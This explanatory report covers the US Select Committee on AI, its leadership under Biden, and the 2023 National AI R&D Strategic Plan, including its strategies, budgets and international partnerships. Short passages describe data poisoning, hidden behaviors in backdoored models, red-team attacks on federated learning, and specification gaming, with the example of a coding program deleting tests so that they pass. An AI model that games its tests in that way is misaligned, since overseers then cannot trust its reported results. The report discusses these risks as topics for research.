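# The Select Committee on AI under Biden and the 2023 National AI R&D Strategic Plan

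## What was the Select Committee on AI, and who led it under Biden?

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence (AI) is a group of senior officials that coordinates AI research across the US federal government. The Trump administration set it up in May 2018. Congress gave its work a legal basis on 1 January 2021, less than three weeks before President Biden took office. Its main publication under Biden was the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2023), which updated the national plan for federal AI research in May 2023. The 2023 plan kept eight strategies from earlier editions and added a ninth, on international collaboration.

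The United States has no science ministry, so it has committees like this one. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for university research, the Department of Energy runs supercomputers, the Pentagon funds its own laboratories, and the Department of Veterans Affairs has an AI institute. Each has its own leadership and gets its own money from Congress. Thirty-two agencies take part in the working group on AI research, according to NITRD, the federal program that hosts the group. The heads of the larger research agencies are supposed to compare plans on the Select Committee.

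### The bodies and what each may decide

Six bodies share the work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) dates from 1976. Its director advises the president on science, and its staff help the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review research spending each year. OSTP runs the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level council that works mostly through committees and subcommittees. The Select Committee on AI is one of those committees.

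The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence (MLAI Subcommittee) sits below the Select Committee. Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018) reported that, at the start, directors and undersecretaries on the main committee would look at the wider environment for AI research, while deputies and assistant directors on the subcommittee handled implementation. Harris (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, noted that the subcommittee's members included officials who made budget decisions for their agencies, so its agreements had some chance of being reflected in spending requests.

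The specialists are one level further down, in a working group on AI research and development. The group is part of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD), which has coordinated federal computing research since a 1991 act of Congress. According to NITRD, OSTP and the Select Committee approved the group on 27 June 2018, with Henry Kautz of NSF and Jeff Alstott of the intelligence community's research agency as its first co-chairs. The group reports to both NITRD's subcommittee and the MLAI Subcommittee. The MLAI Subcommittee reports to both the Select Committee and the NSTC's Committee on Technology.

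The sixth body, the National AI Initiative Office, is a staff office inside OSTP. Under the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* provisions, it gives the Select Committee technical and administrative support, serves as the contact point on federal AI activities for agencies, companies and universities, and conducts regular public outreach. It has no authority over any agency's research.

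The committee's second meeting, on 30 November 2018, shows roughly how a plan moves through this structure. According to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018), the members reviewed a summary of public comments on the 2016 research plan and discussed how to track agencies' work on the plan. They then gave guidance to the MLAI Subcommittee and the working group, and the working group did the drafting. The 2023 plan was developed in much the same way. Its 27 writers were mostly agency scientists and program managers, and its cover carried the Select Committee's name.

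None of these bodies controls an agency's budget. Each agency draws up its own request, OMB and the president decide what goes to Congress, and Congress appropriates the money. The Select Committee can contribute to this process by publishing priorities and by proposing a coordinated AI budget across agencies to OMB. According to the White House's *AI for American Innovation* page, agencies "take into account" the priorities in their proposals "as appropriate" to their missions. The page also describes the committee as overseeing the coordinated budget, but the U.S. Code says only "propose", and OMB can ignore the proposal.

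Agencies sort their computing research into categories called Program Component Areas, one of which is AI. NITRD's role is to add up the agencies' budget figures and send them to Congress. The National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022) put the total request for computing research, including AI, at $9.6 billion, up from the $7.8 billion requested a year earlier. The supplement also served as the AI budget report that the law requires within 90 days of the president's request. Biden sent that request to Congress on 28 March 2022, but Arati Prabhakar, by then OSTP's director, signed the supplement's covering letter on 28 November, about five months past the deadline. By that time agencies had already made the choices that the figures recorded, so the report could do little to influence them.

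### The 2018 charter and the first leaders

Michael Kratsios, then deputy US chief technology officer, announced the committee on 10 May 2018 at a White House summit on AI and industry. "We cannot be passive," he told the audience, in a speech that AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* (2018) set against China's spending on the field and recent calls for an American strategy. The charter carries the same date. (A White House page from the Biden years puts the committee's creation in June 2018, which was the month of its first meeting.)

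The National Science and Technology Council's charter gave the committee five functions, all of them advisory or facilitating:

- to help agencies plan and coordinate their AI research;
- to identify priorities, including research critical to national security, and recommend options to the administration;
- to encourage agency programs and partnerships with universities and industry;
- to find ways of improving federal datasets and opening data and computing to outside researchers;
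- to work with other NSTC committees and help clear documents for publication.

The charter called for three co-chairs, one each from OSTP, NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. By November 2018 they were Kratsios for OSTP, France Córdova for NSF and Steven Walker for DARPA. The other seats went to the Commerce undersecretary who runs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, the Energy Department's undersecretary for science, and the director of the intelligence community's research agency. The National Security Council, OMB and the federal chief information officer's staff sent representatives. Not counting these representatives or OSTP's co-chair, three of the six members came from defense or intelligence.

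### How the committee acquired a legal mandate

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (the 2020 AI Initiative Act) as part of that year's defense authorization bill, which became law on 1 January 2021. The Act requires an interagency committee on AI and a strategic plan for AI research. It leaves the OSTP director to "establish or designate" the committee through the NSTC and does not mention the Select Committee by name.

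The Trump White House quickly designated its existing Select Committee on AI as the senior body to which the new Act refers. It issued a new charter for the committee on 5 January 2021. Harris quoted the White House's explanation that the re-chartering was in accordance with the Act and gave the committee "a broader scope and membership". On 12 January, in the statement launching the National AI Initiative Office, the White House announced that the committee would be expanded, made permanent, and serve as that senior body. The committee therefore took on its legal role between those dates, in the last two weeks of the Trump administration.

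Although the committee is described as permanent, the Act ends the National AI Initiative, the program that the committee exists to coordinate, on 1 January 2031. Congress would have to renew the Initiative for the committee's statutory duties to continue past that date.

The Act also changed who leads the committee. Under the U.S. Code, the OSTP director co-chairs it with a representative of the Department of Commerce, NSF or the Department of Energy. The second seat rotates every year and the OSTP director picks who fills it, so the arrangement favors OSTP.

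### The chair from Lander to Prabhakar

By law, the OSTP director chairs the Select Committee, so its leadership under Biden depended on who held that office, which was unsettled for the first 20 months.

OSTP had no confirmed director when Biden took office on 20 January 2021, and Kei Koizumi, a longtime official there, was acting director until June. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches AI.gov* (2021) announced on 5 May that OSTP had relaunched AI.gov, the National AI Initiative's public website.

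Eric Lander, a geneticist who had led the Broad Institute, became director of OSTP on 2 June 2021. Eight days later OSTP and NSF set up the task force that designed the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing and data for researchers. Congress had ordered the task force in the 2020 AI Initiative Act, as the White House noted in *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021). On 2 February 2022 OSTP took the first public step towards the 2023 plan by asking for comments on how to update the 2019 edition. Five days later Lander announced his resignation, after an internal investigation into his treatment of staff, and he left on 18 February.

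Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and OSTP's deputy director for science and society, then performed the duties of director until 3 October 2022 without holding the title. Francis Collins, the former head of the National Institutes of Health, took over the separate job of advising the president on science. Nelson's duties included chairing the Select Committee, so she can reasonably be counted as its interim head. The comment period on the plan closed on 4 March, two weeks into her tenure, and the agencies began reviewing the comments under her. Her best-known work at OSTP was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, non-binding guidance on protecting the public that the White House published on 4 October.

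Lynne Parker, a computer scientist who had directed the National AI Initiative Office since its launch, left in August 2022. By November the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC) listed Prabhakar as the office's director, so she led OSTP, the NSTC, the Select Committee and the office meant to support the committee.

Prabhakar, an applied physicist who had earlier run both NIST and DARPA, took office on 3 October 2022 and stayed until the administration ended on 20 January 2025. Work on updating the strategic plan had begun before she arrived. In the November 2022 supplement, the agencies reported that the National AI Initiative Office, NITRD and the MLAI Subcommittee were still working together on the update, which the committee published in May 2023. Also under Prabhakar, the National Science and Technology Council published its *2020–2024 Progress Report* (2024), which describes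 what agencies had done under each of the nine strategies.

The 2023 plan is therefore hard to credit to any one director. OSTP opened the consultation under Lander and received the comments under Nelson, and the committee finished and published the text under Prabhakar. The career staff changed less. Faisal D'Souza of NITRD's coordination office was executive secretary of the MLAI Subcommittee and technical coordinator of the working group in both May 2023 and July 2024. He was also on the writing teams of both documents.

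### The rotating co-chairs

The 2023 plan lists Prabhakar as chair and three "rotating co-chairs": Laurie Locascio of the Department of Commerce, Sethuraman Panchanathan of NSF and Geraldine Richmond of the Department of Energy. The 2024 progress report lists the same three. This does not quite match the Act, which provides for one rotating co-chair a year, and neither list shows whose year it was. The three may have taken formal turns, with the NSTC listing them all as a courtesy, or the rotation may have lapsed into a standing group of three under OSTP.

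Locascio was the undersecretary who ran NIST, which specializes in measurement, including technical standards, benchmarks and test methods. Ten of the 27 people who wrote the 2023 plan came from NIST, compared with two from the Energy Department and one from NSF.

Panchanathan's agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), connected the committee to universities. Harris described NSF as having been a primary nondefense source of federal money for outside AI research for decades. NSF also led the National AI Research Institutes, university centers that began in August 2020 with seven awards worth $140 million over five years.

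Richmond was under secretary for science and innovation at the Energy Department, which owns the government's largest research computers. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was one of the two fastest computers in the world when the Select Committee first met.

### The MLAI Subcommittee in 2023 and 2024

The subcommittee's leadership changed more than the main committee's did between the 2023 plan and the 2024 progress report. The first column of names below comes from the plan and the second from the progress report.

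| Agency | Co-chairs in May 2023 | Co-chairs in July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| OSTP | Tess deBlanc-Knowles, senior policy advisor | Travis Hoppe, assistant director for AI research and development; Diane Staheli, assistant director for AI applications |
| NSF | Erwin Gianchandani, assistant director for technology, innovation and partnerships | Tess deBlanc-Knowles, special assistant to the director for AI |
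| Department of Energy | Stephen Binkley, National Nuclear Security Administration | Ceren Susut, associate director for advanced scientific computing research |
| NIST | Elham Tabassi, associate director for emerging technology | Elham Tabassi, chief AI advisor |

Only Tabassi remained a co-chair at the same agency. DeBlanc-Knowles also remained a co-chair but moved from OSTP to NSF, and OSTP went from one co-chair to two. In May 2023 none of the four co-chairs had "AI" in their title, but fourteen months later four of the five did. In between, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, which gave agencies a long list of new tasks. The new titles probably reflect that added work.

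The record is less complete for the earlier Biden years. The MLAI Subcommittee co-wrote the November 2022 budget supplement, but the leadership page at the front lists the NITRD Subcommittee's co-chairs, not the MLAI Subcommittee's.

### What happened to DARPA

DARPA co-led the committee in 2018 but was not among its leaders in 2023 or 2024, mostly because of the 2020 AI Initiative Act. Once the Select Committee became the body that the Act requires, the co-chair serving alongside OSTP had to come from a rotation of Commerce, NSF and Energy, which excluded DARPA as a Pentagon agency. Congress's reasons can only be inferred, but the bill began in the House science committee, which oversees those civilian research agencies and has no authority over the Pentagon. The defense bill that included the Act dealt with military AI in separate provisions.

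There is no sign that the Biden administration pushed DARPA out. The rule was already in force when Stefanie Tompkins became the agency's director in March 2021 (ExecutiveGov, *DARPA Vet Stefanie Tompkins Takes Up Role as Agency's Director*). The NSTC did not name her as a co-chair in either the 2023 plan or the 2024 progress report. She was probably an ordinary member, because the 2018 charter gave DARPA's director a seat and a new charter that broadened the membership is unlikely to have removed it. The lists in the two documents can't confirm this because they include only the chairs.

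DARPA was still represented at a lower level by Kathleen Fisher, who sat on the NITRD Subcommittee in November 2022. No DARPA official helped write the 2023 plan, whose only writer from the Defense Department was Richard Paladino of the Missile Defense Agency. A year later, Neil Gerr of DARPA was on the twelve-person team that produced the 2024 progress report. In that report, the National Science and Technology Council credited DARPA with work under five of the nine strategies, including long-term research and the safety and security of AI systems.

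## What did the 2023 plan ask federal agencies to research?

Under the U.S. Code, the Select Committee had two years from 1 January 2021 to develop a strategic plan for AI, with goals, priorities and metrics for federal agencies' work, and it must update the plan at least every three years. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) came out in May 2023, at least four months late. Counting from then, the next update was due by May 2026.

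The committee built on two earlier editions, from 2016 and 2019. OSTP's request for comments in February 2022 drew more than 60 replies from researchers, professional societies, civil society groups and individuals. Many endorsed the existing structure. Most raised either the ethical, legal and societal effects of AI or its safety and security, which were already Strategies 3 and 4. The committee concluded that these concerns had become a higher priority for academia, industry and the public, though sixty-odd replies are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. By comparison, a Commerce Department agency received 1,476 comments when it asked about AI accountability in April 2023, according to the National Science and Technology Council.

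The comment period closed almost nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The finished plan mentions GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so revisions were still under way a year after the last comments arrived. The delay allowed the plan to cover newer generative AI systems, which produce text, images or other content.

The committee judged that the 2019 strategies were still broadly valid and left regulation to other federal documents. The plan divides each strategy into research topics called "lines of effort".

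| Strategy | Subject | Lines of effort | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Long-term investment in fundamental and responsible research | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | Collaboration between people and AI | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | Ethical, legal and societal implications | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Safety and security | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Shared data and environments for training and testing | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | Standards and benchmarks | 5 | 5 |
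| 7 | Workforce needs | 10 | 4 |
| 8 | Public-private partnerships | 3 | 3 |
| 9 | International collaboration (new) | 4 | 4 |

Safety and security has the fewest topics and the fewest pages, even though it was one of the two subjects that dominated the comments.

### General-purpose models and basic research

Much of Strategy 1 covers a broad range of computer science topics, from data cleaning and robot perception to brain-inspired chips and the energy use of computing. Its main new emphasis is general-purpose AI. The National Science and Technology Council wrote that most research so far had improved AI at individual tasks, and that harder problems in science and technology would need systems that work across many domains.

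The plan describes foundation models as a step in that direction. Developers train these models on large amounts of unlabeled data and then adapt them to many uses, such as law or healthcare. The committee wanted research to fix their known faults: they produce false information, they repeat biases from the internet text used to train them, and attackers can manipulate them. It also wanted ways to explain their outputs and to protect personal information in the training data. Companies were already selling such models, and the passage does not propose that agencies build their own. The Energy Department went further in February 2024, when it invited proposals to develop foundation models for computational science.

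Researchers had no unified theory of what AI systems can and cannot do, or of why generative models acquire new abilities. The committee asked for work on "computational solvability", to find out which classes of problem AI algorithms could solve in principle. If a problem is unsolvable, researchers can look for approximate answers instead. By 2024, the Defense Department was funding a related program to develop a mathematical theory of deep learning that would replace trial and error in designing neural networks.

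Strategy 1 also promotes federated learning, a way to train a model on data that the owners cannot share. For example, several hospitals can each train a copy of a model on their own patient records, which never leave the hospital. Each hospital sends only its model updates to a central system, which combines them and returns the improved model for another round, until the model is accurate enough. Open problems include working with machines of very different computing power, handling skewed local data, and protecting the updates.

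### How much testing is enough?

The committee built Strategy 4 around the question of how much testing is enough before anyone deploys a system that is non-deterministic or that nobody can fully explain, but it did not try to answer that question. Ordinary software usually gives the same output for the same input, and an engineer can read the code to see how it will handle untested cases. A large neural network may answer the same question differently twice, and its developers cannot reliably predict its behavior by inspecting it, so each test shows only a sample of what it might do.

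A project in the 2024 progress report shows how hard it is to test an AI system for rare failures. DARPA demonstrated a system that warns landing aircraft of objects on or near the runway, and the National Science and Technology Council reported no false alarms and no missed objects in eight test flights. The result is encouraging, but a system that failed on one flight in a hundred would still complete eight flights without an error about 92 percent of the time.

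Formal verification can offer stronger assurance. Engineers specify precisely what a program must and must not do, then prove mathematically that it always complies. The committee wanted new formal methods to establish the limits of an AI system's behavior, along with programming languages and compilers designed for more robust AI. A precise specification is harder to write for "give sound medical advice" than for "stay 500 feet from other aircraft." NSF runs its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The program similarly requires researchers who say that a system meets a safety specification to support this with mathematical proof, or with analysis that experiments confirm.

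Larger systems often contain many AI and conventional parts, and the committee called these "systems-of-systems" one of the most pressing challenges in testing at scale. It asked for methods to verify each part in the setting where it will operate, and then to evaluate the whole. Evaluating the whole is necessary because parts that work individually can fail together. For example, a car's camera and braking software might each pass their own tests, yet cause a crash if the camera's warning reaches the brakes too late.

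The security half of Strategy 4 covers deliberate attacks. In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the data that a system learns from or receives. Changes that no person would notice in an image or recording can alter how the system processes it. In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct private training data. The plan recommends more research on red teaming, in which trusted partners try to compromise the system as an attacker would. It also warns that developers rely on only a few software tools, so one compromised tool could affect many systems.

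Agencies already had projects on several of these problems. NIST was running a public challenge to detect models trained on contaminated data that might contain hidden behaviors. DARPA's program on defenses against deceptive inputs was ending, as was the program behind the runway system. In its supplement to the 2025 budget, NITRD attributed a $32.8 million drop in DARPA's request for core AI research to completed programs, including these two.

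### The passage on existential risk

The plan covers long-term dangers in three sentences at the end of its section on building safe AI. The National Science and Technology Council named "the existential risk associated with the development of artificial general intelligence", whether through self-modifying AI or other means. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, and an existential risk is one that threatens humanity's survival or future. The council also wrote that AI could become so entangled in daily life that it causes large social or environmental problems nobody can now predict.

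The plan's third example is specification gaming, in which a system learns to meet a numerical target without doing the task the target is meant to measure. A coding program told to make every test pass might delete the tests. The committee said all these risks were hard to quantify and needed more research.

The plan's passage on existential risk did not say what research to do or which agency should do it. Neither of Strategy 4's two lines of effort deals specifically with long-term risk, although the section on security mentions a need for ways to measure "goal alignment". The progress report's chapter on Strategy 4 describes work at eleven agencies and departments, but none of the projects it names is about artificial general intelligence or specification gaming. The passage put existential risk into an official federal research plan, but there is little sign that it led to any research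 in the following year.

### People, ethics and jobs

Strategy 2 starts from three roles that the 2016 plan gave to AI: helping people with side tasks, stepping in when they are overloaded, and doing tasks that people do badly. By 2023 the committee wanted research on AI as a teammate that adapts to its human partners and anticipates their intentions. It asked for models that predict how well a mixed team will perform, and for "recorders" that let investigators reconstruct failures. Many organizations use human review as their main safeguard, but the committee warned that a "human in the loop" does not always catch a system's errors and can make the system look more reliable than it is.

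By the time of the 2023 plan, publications on fairness and transparency in AI had increased fivefold in a decade, and the government had issued the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a NIST framework for managing AI risk. Under Strategy 3, the committee wanted researchers to turn such principles into design requirements. This is partly a technical problem, since some well-known mathematical definitions of bias conflict and somebody has to choose between them. The committee also suggested review boards that would weigh the possible harms of AI research before it begins. The Department of Veterans Affairs piloted a similar review, and its researchers reported in September 2023 that it had identified research proposals with too few protections against risk.

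Strategy 7 deals with the AI workforce. The 2019 plan had called for more studies of this workforce, but four years later the committee still could not say exactly who belonged to it. The committee knew that universities were struggling to keep up with student demand, that fewer US citizens and permanent residents were enrolling in doctoral programs, and that half of the AI experts in American universities and companies were born abroad. It was particularly worried about what the fall in doctoral enrollment meant for government jobs that require a security clearance. The committee's proposals included better labor data, retraining courses, and posts that let professors work in both universities and industry.

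### Data, standards and partnerships

Three strategies are about resources that researchers share. Strategy 5 responds to a growing gap between researchers who could afford large-scale computing and those who could not, which was driving academics into industry. The committee wanted to make government data easier for outsiders to find and use, give smaller institutions more computing power (partly through NAIRR), and have the federal government test private systems. Its model for these tests was NIST's program for measuring the accuracy of commercial facial recognition.

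The main change under Strategy 6 was that work on AI standards had outpaced work on tests, especially tests of trustworthiness. The committee proposed a federal catalog of approved tests and research on how to audit large numbers of systems. It also suggested that agencies write AI standards into their purchasing requirements, which would give companies a commercial reason to adopt them.

Strategy 8, which dates from 2019, promotes partnerships with companies and universities, and the 2023 edition puts more emphasis on civil society groups. The National Science and Technology Council wanted companies to share data and models, but it acknowledged that trained models earn money for their owners, who would probably leave any partnership that forced them to release their work.

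### The metrics and the progress report

The Act requires metrics, and the plan's last page proposes seven:

- spending on AI research;
- spending on AI education and training, including the number of scholarships and fellowships;
- the number of programs that involve several agencies, and how many of these have outside partners;
- spending on NAIRR;
- the number and diversity of NAIRR's users;
- the number of datasets available through NAIRR;
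- the number of federally supported AI testbeds.

Almost all of these measures count money, programs or facilities, and three depend on a resource that did not yet exist. None would show whether AI systems had become safer or whether the research had produced anything useful. The list is open to the same complaint the committee made about developers in its chapter on Strategy 6, that they judge AI by "a handful of typical metrics" that miss how a system performs in real use. In the committee's defense, basic research can take years to produce results, agencies already collect several of these numbers, and the plan calls the list an initial set.

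The committee intended the metrics for its periodic progress reports, the first of which to follow the plan was released in July 2024. The report is weak as an evaluation. In it, the National Science and Technology Council gave a chart of AI research spending and a table with crosses showing which of 21 agencies worked on each strategy. A cross means only "some level of effort". NASA, which reported $6.6 million of AI research in the 2023 fiscal year, gets the same mark for safety work as DARPA, which reported $334.9 million. Most of the report consists of examples that the agencies chose themselves. It also covers the years from 2020, so some of the work predates the plan.

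### What agencies spent on AI research

In its budget figures, NITRD separates "core AI", where AI is the main subject of the research, from AI work that agencies report under other headings, such as robotics or data management. The table below combines figures from two budget supplements, one for 2023 from the National Science and Technology Council and one for 2025 from NITRD, and leaves out supplemental funding.

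| Fiscal year | Type of figure | Core AI ($m) | Other headings ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Actual | 1,578.2 | 831.4 | 2,409.6 |
| 2022 | Enacted | 1,733.7 | 816.6 | 2,550.3 |
| 2023 | Requested | 1,831.1 | 816.2 | 2,647.3 |
| 2023 | Actual | 1,914.2 | 1,207.7 | 3,121.9 |
| 2024 | Enacted | 1,789.0 | 1,188.5 | 2,977.5 |
| 2025 | Requested | 1,954.5 | 1,361.6 | 3,316.1 |

Total spending rose by 30 percent between 2021 and 2023, but about three-quarters of the increase came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The president requested $558.6 million for NIH for 2023, while the final accounts show $1,071.9 million. A jump that large within one budget year looks more like a change in what NIH counted as AI than like new money, though this is only an inference. The other agencies together spent slightly less in 2023 than the president had requested for them.

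NITRD's reporting began with the 2020 budget request and at first covered only nondefense research. Adding the Pentagon made the total much larger, so later totals aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. Nondefense spending alone fell slightly, from $1,753.7 million in 2021 to $1,728.2 million in 2022.

In the 2024 budget, the first it passed after the plan came out, Congress gave AI research 4.6 percent less than agencies had spent the year before. NSF's AI research funding fell by $170.4 million, more than the net decline across all agencies. Yet the progress report describes "unprecedented growth" from 2018 to 2024. Its 2024 figures seem to come from the president's request, since Executive Gov, a trade publication, summarized them as a request for $3.1 billion, including $1.9 billion for core AI. Congress provided about $3.0 billion, including $1.8 billion for core AI.

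These figures don't show how much agencies spent on each strategy. NITRD describes its accounting as aligned with the 2019 plan's strategies, but its tables divide the money by agency and by technical field, such as robotics.

### No ranking, budgets or deadlines

The main objection to the plan is that it does not set priorities. It lists 47 lines of effort across nine strategies without ranking them or giving funding amounts or dates. The wording does not make the priorities clearer, because the plan describes an "urgent" or "immediate" need for research on energy-efficient algorithms, on AI governance and on methods that work for very large models.

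The Select Committee on AI is a coordinating body and cannot appropriate money, so a budget or deadline in the plan would not have bound anyone. A broad plan may even be more useful to agencies, since almost any program manager can cite it to support a proposal.

That reply explains the lack of budgets better than the lack of a ranking. The Act requires the committee to "determine and prioritize" areas of research that need federal leadership. Under the U.S. Code, the committee's proposed annual coordinated budget is also meant to balance funding well enough to meet its goals and priorities. The committee can hardly judge that balance without deciding which goals matter most.

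A ranking of priorities might have helped with the National AI Research Institutes. The committee called continued support for such efforts "key" to long-term partnerships, but the institutes' funding fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024, according to NITRD. Some of the drop may reflect the timing of awards. If it was a real cut, OMB and Congress had no guidance from the plan on what to cut instead.

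## What did the new strategy on international collaboration ask for, and what followed?

Strategy 9 was the only new strategy in the 2023 plan. The committee justified it mainly in terms of national advantage, though it also argued that science is collaborative by nature. The United States still spent more on research and development each year than any other country, but the National Science and Technology Council wrote that competitors were trying to outpace it. The number of AI publications worldwide had doubled between 2010 and 2020, and they came from a wider range of countries. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, had found in 2022 that no single nation led in every area of science and engineering. The committee concluded that the country could remain "a central hub" of AI research only if it kept taking part in international programs and attracting researchers from abroad.

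### What agencies were to do

The strategy's first aim was to make trustworthy AI a shared international norm. The committee took its list of what makes AI trustworthy from an order President Trump signed in December 2020 and added "advancing equity" at the end. Agencies were to work with like-minded countries on methods that build public trust, and the United States was to keep leading in the Group of Seven and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. Agencies could also help countries with little AI research develop more.

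Under the second line, on common standards and frameworks, the committee asked for joint research on metrics, test methods and security standards. It suggested that agencies issue joint calls for proposals with foreign funders and look into shared computing facilities. It also wanted research on how countries with different security rules could share sensitive data, and on how national systems could work together while owners kept control of their data.

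The third line, on the exchange of people and ideas, relied heavily on existing programs. The committee proposed AI tracks in the Fulbright Program and in the Embassy Science Fellows Program, which sends federal scientists to US embassies. It also proposed short exchanges with foreign institutions, modeled on a US law that lets federal agencies swap staff with universities and state governments. Finally, it wanted more grand challenges, in which governments invite anyone to solve a specific problem.

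Under the fourth line, AI for global benefit, agencies were to invest with like-minded countries in AI for health, natural disasters, pollution and food production. They were also to study how to counter AI used for repression or crime, and to use alliances to "restrict competitors and adversarial nations from gaining access" to advanced AI tools.

The strategy gave few firm instructions. It mostly listed things that agencies "should consider" or "can also consider," and none of the plan's seven metrics measured anything international.

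### Open to partners, closed to rivals

The committee wanted agencies to share data and researchers with other countries and to help keep advanced AI away from some of them. It tried to reconcile these aims by distinguishing between countries. Like-minded countries would get joint projects and exchanges. Agencies were to assess the risks of joint research with countries that might not share democratic values or respect for human rights. The committee left open talks even with adversaries, but asked for "careful consideration" of the benefits and risks.

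Sorting countries solves only part of the problem, because universities publish most of their basic research, and researchers in China can read it as easily as researchers in Australia. Researchers also change jobs and countries, and the committee wanted more of them to come to the United States. The strategy contains no test, such as a list of sensitive subjects, for telling safe exchanges from risky ones, so NSF and the Pentagon could reach different conclusions about the same foreign laboratory.

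There are reasons to leave this vague. Export controls and visas have their own laws and agencies, and the risk of a joint project depends heavily on the details. A ban on contact with rivals would also have ended some useful work. The US patent office, for example, exchanges information on AI with its Chinese, Japanese, South Korean and European counterparts, and in June 2023 the five offices completed a study of how each examines AI-related inventions. The National Science and Technology Council counted this as progress under Strategy 9, in the only entry there that names China as a partner.

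### The US-UK privacy prizes

The committee's main example of a successful grand challenge was a contest to strengthen privacy in federated learning, which lets data owners train a model together without pooling their data.

The two governments announced the contest in December 2021 and launched it in July 2022. In November, they chose 12 winning papers from 76 entries and awarded $157,000, according to NSF's *Winners Announced in First Phase of U.S.-UK Privacy-Enhancing Technologies Prize Challenges*. They named the final winners on 30 March 2023 at the second Summit for Democracy (White House 2023). NIST's *US-UK PETs Prize Challenge* page lists a joint prize pool of $1.6 million and prizes of $675,000 in the American contest.

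Some teams looked for suspicious payments in artificial data from Swift, the bank messaging company. Others predicted who would catch a disease in an artificial population built at the University of Virginia. Red teams of privacy researchers then attacked the prototypes.

A Rutgers University team won the American financial-crime prize with a system that it said was about as accurate as one trained on pooled data. But the winning red team, from ETH Zurich, reported attacks that revealed, with near-perfect accuracy, a private marker that banks attach to accounts. It also found that the pandemic systems had little practical value, because they did no better than models that each data owner could train alone with more privacy. These are the contestants' own summaries, but they suggest that the technology was not yet ready to carry sensitive data between countries.

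The contest ended before the plan came out, so Strategy 9 did not influence it. NIST now lists the contest as closed. Most of the American prizewinners released their code, and $140,000 of the prize money was for open-source work.

### The Australian program

NSF signed a memorandum of understanding with CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, in 2022, according to CSIRO's *National Science Foundation* page. On 3 June 2022, NSF's *Dear Colleague Letter* invited joint proposals on responsible and equitable AI. The letter referred applicants to ethical principles in the 2019 edition of the national plan, so that edition had a small influence on what the agencies funded.

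NSF announced the first three grants in February 2023, with $1.8 million from the United States and $2.3 million from Australia. The Australian figure is probably in Australian dollars, because CSIRO capped its share at AUD 850,000 per project. One project is about allocating water and vaccines fairly, and another is about how biased data distorts predictions of disease spread.

Three more projects followed in November 2023, on clean energy, climate change and the modeling of dynamic systems. By then the two agencies had put AUD 9.6 million into six projects, according to CSIRO's *NSF AI Research* page. Of the three partnerships, only this one is known to have funded new research after the plan appeared. NSF's $1.8 million for the first round was less than 0.1% of federal spending on AI research that year.

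CSIRO funds its side of a project for at most three years, so the first three projects should have finished by now and the others should be close to finishing. CSIRO lists no later round. NSF has marked *Announcing Collaboration Opportunities in Responsible and Equitable AI*, the web version of the 2022 call, as archived. Agencies routinely archive old calls, so this is not evidence of a cancellation. The program seems to have reached its planned end without a successor.

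### The European arrangement

The State Department and the European Commission's digital policy directorate signed their arrangement on 27 January 2023, four months before the plan. *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) promised "a joint development model" in five fields: extreme weather and climate, emergency response, health, the electric grid and agriculture. The European Commission's *The European Union and the United States of America strengthen cooperation* (2023) added that the partners would share findings with countries with similar values but without the means to manage such problems. That announcement did not mention any money.

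Fourteen months later, the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024) announced no finished tool or shared dataset. It reported "substantial progress" in weather, energy, emergency response and reconstruction, meaning that working groups had defined "critical milestones for deliverables." In health and agriculture it reported only "constructive progress."

The two sides had committed to this research through the Trade and Technology Council, which last met in April 2024. *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump*, published by the Polish Institute of International Affairs in March 2025, predicted that the new administration would ignore the council but not abolish it. Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, wrote the same year that American trade measures had cast doubt on whether such coordination was viable. The European Commission's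 *Welcome to the Trade and Technology Council Community* page now describes the format as "no longer active" and says its online forum will close on 30 September 2026.

The research arrangement may still formally be in force, since neither side appears to have announced its end. But the German Marshall Fund's *Where Transatlantic AI Cooperation Can Still Work* urges policymakers to consider "reviving" the arrangement's work if a planned US-EU dialogue on digital policy takes place, which implies that the work has stopped.

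### What the progress report credits to Strategy 9

The National Science and Technology Council listed work by 12 agencies under Strategy 9 in its 2024 progress report, but gave no budget for any of it. The table shows eight of the entries that can be dated.

| Agency | Activity | Date |
|---|---|---|
| NSF | Call for proposals with CSIRO | June 2022 |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | Workshop in South Korea on AI for weather and climate | October 2022 |
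| NIST | US-UK privacy prizes | Ended March 2023 |
| Patent and Trademark Office | Five-office study of AI-related inventions | Completed June 2023 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | Second annual summit on AI in health care | September 2023 |
| Federal Highway Administration | Transport project with six countries | Fiscal year 2024 |
| Department of Homeland Security | Quarterly research exchange with Sweden | 2024 |
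| NSF | Framework for joint research with Italy | 2024 |

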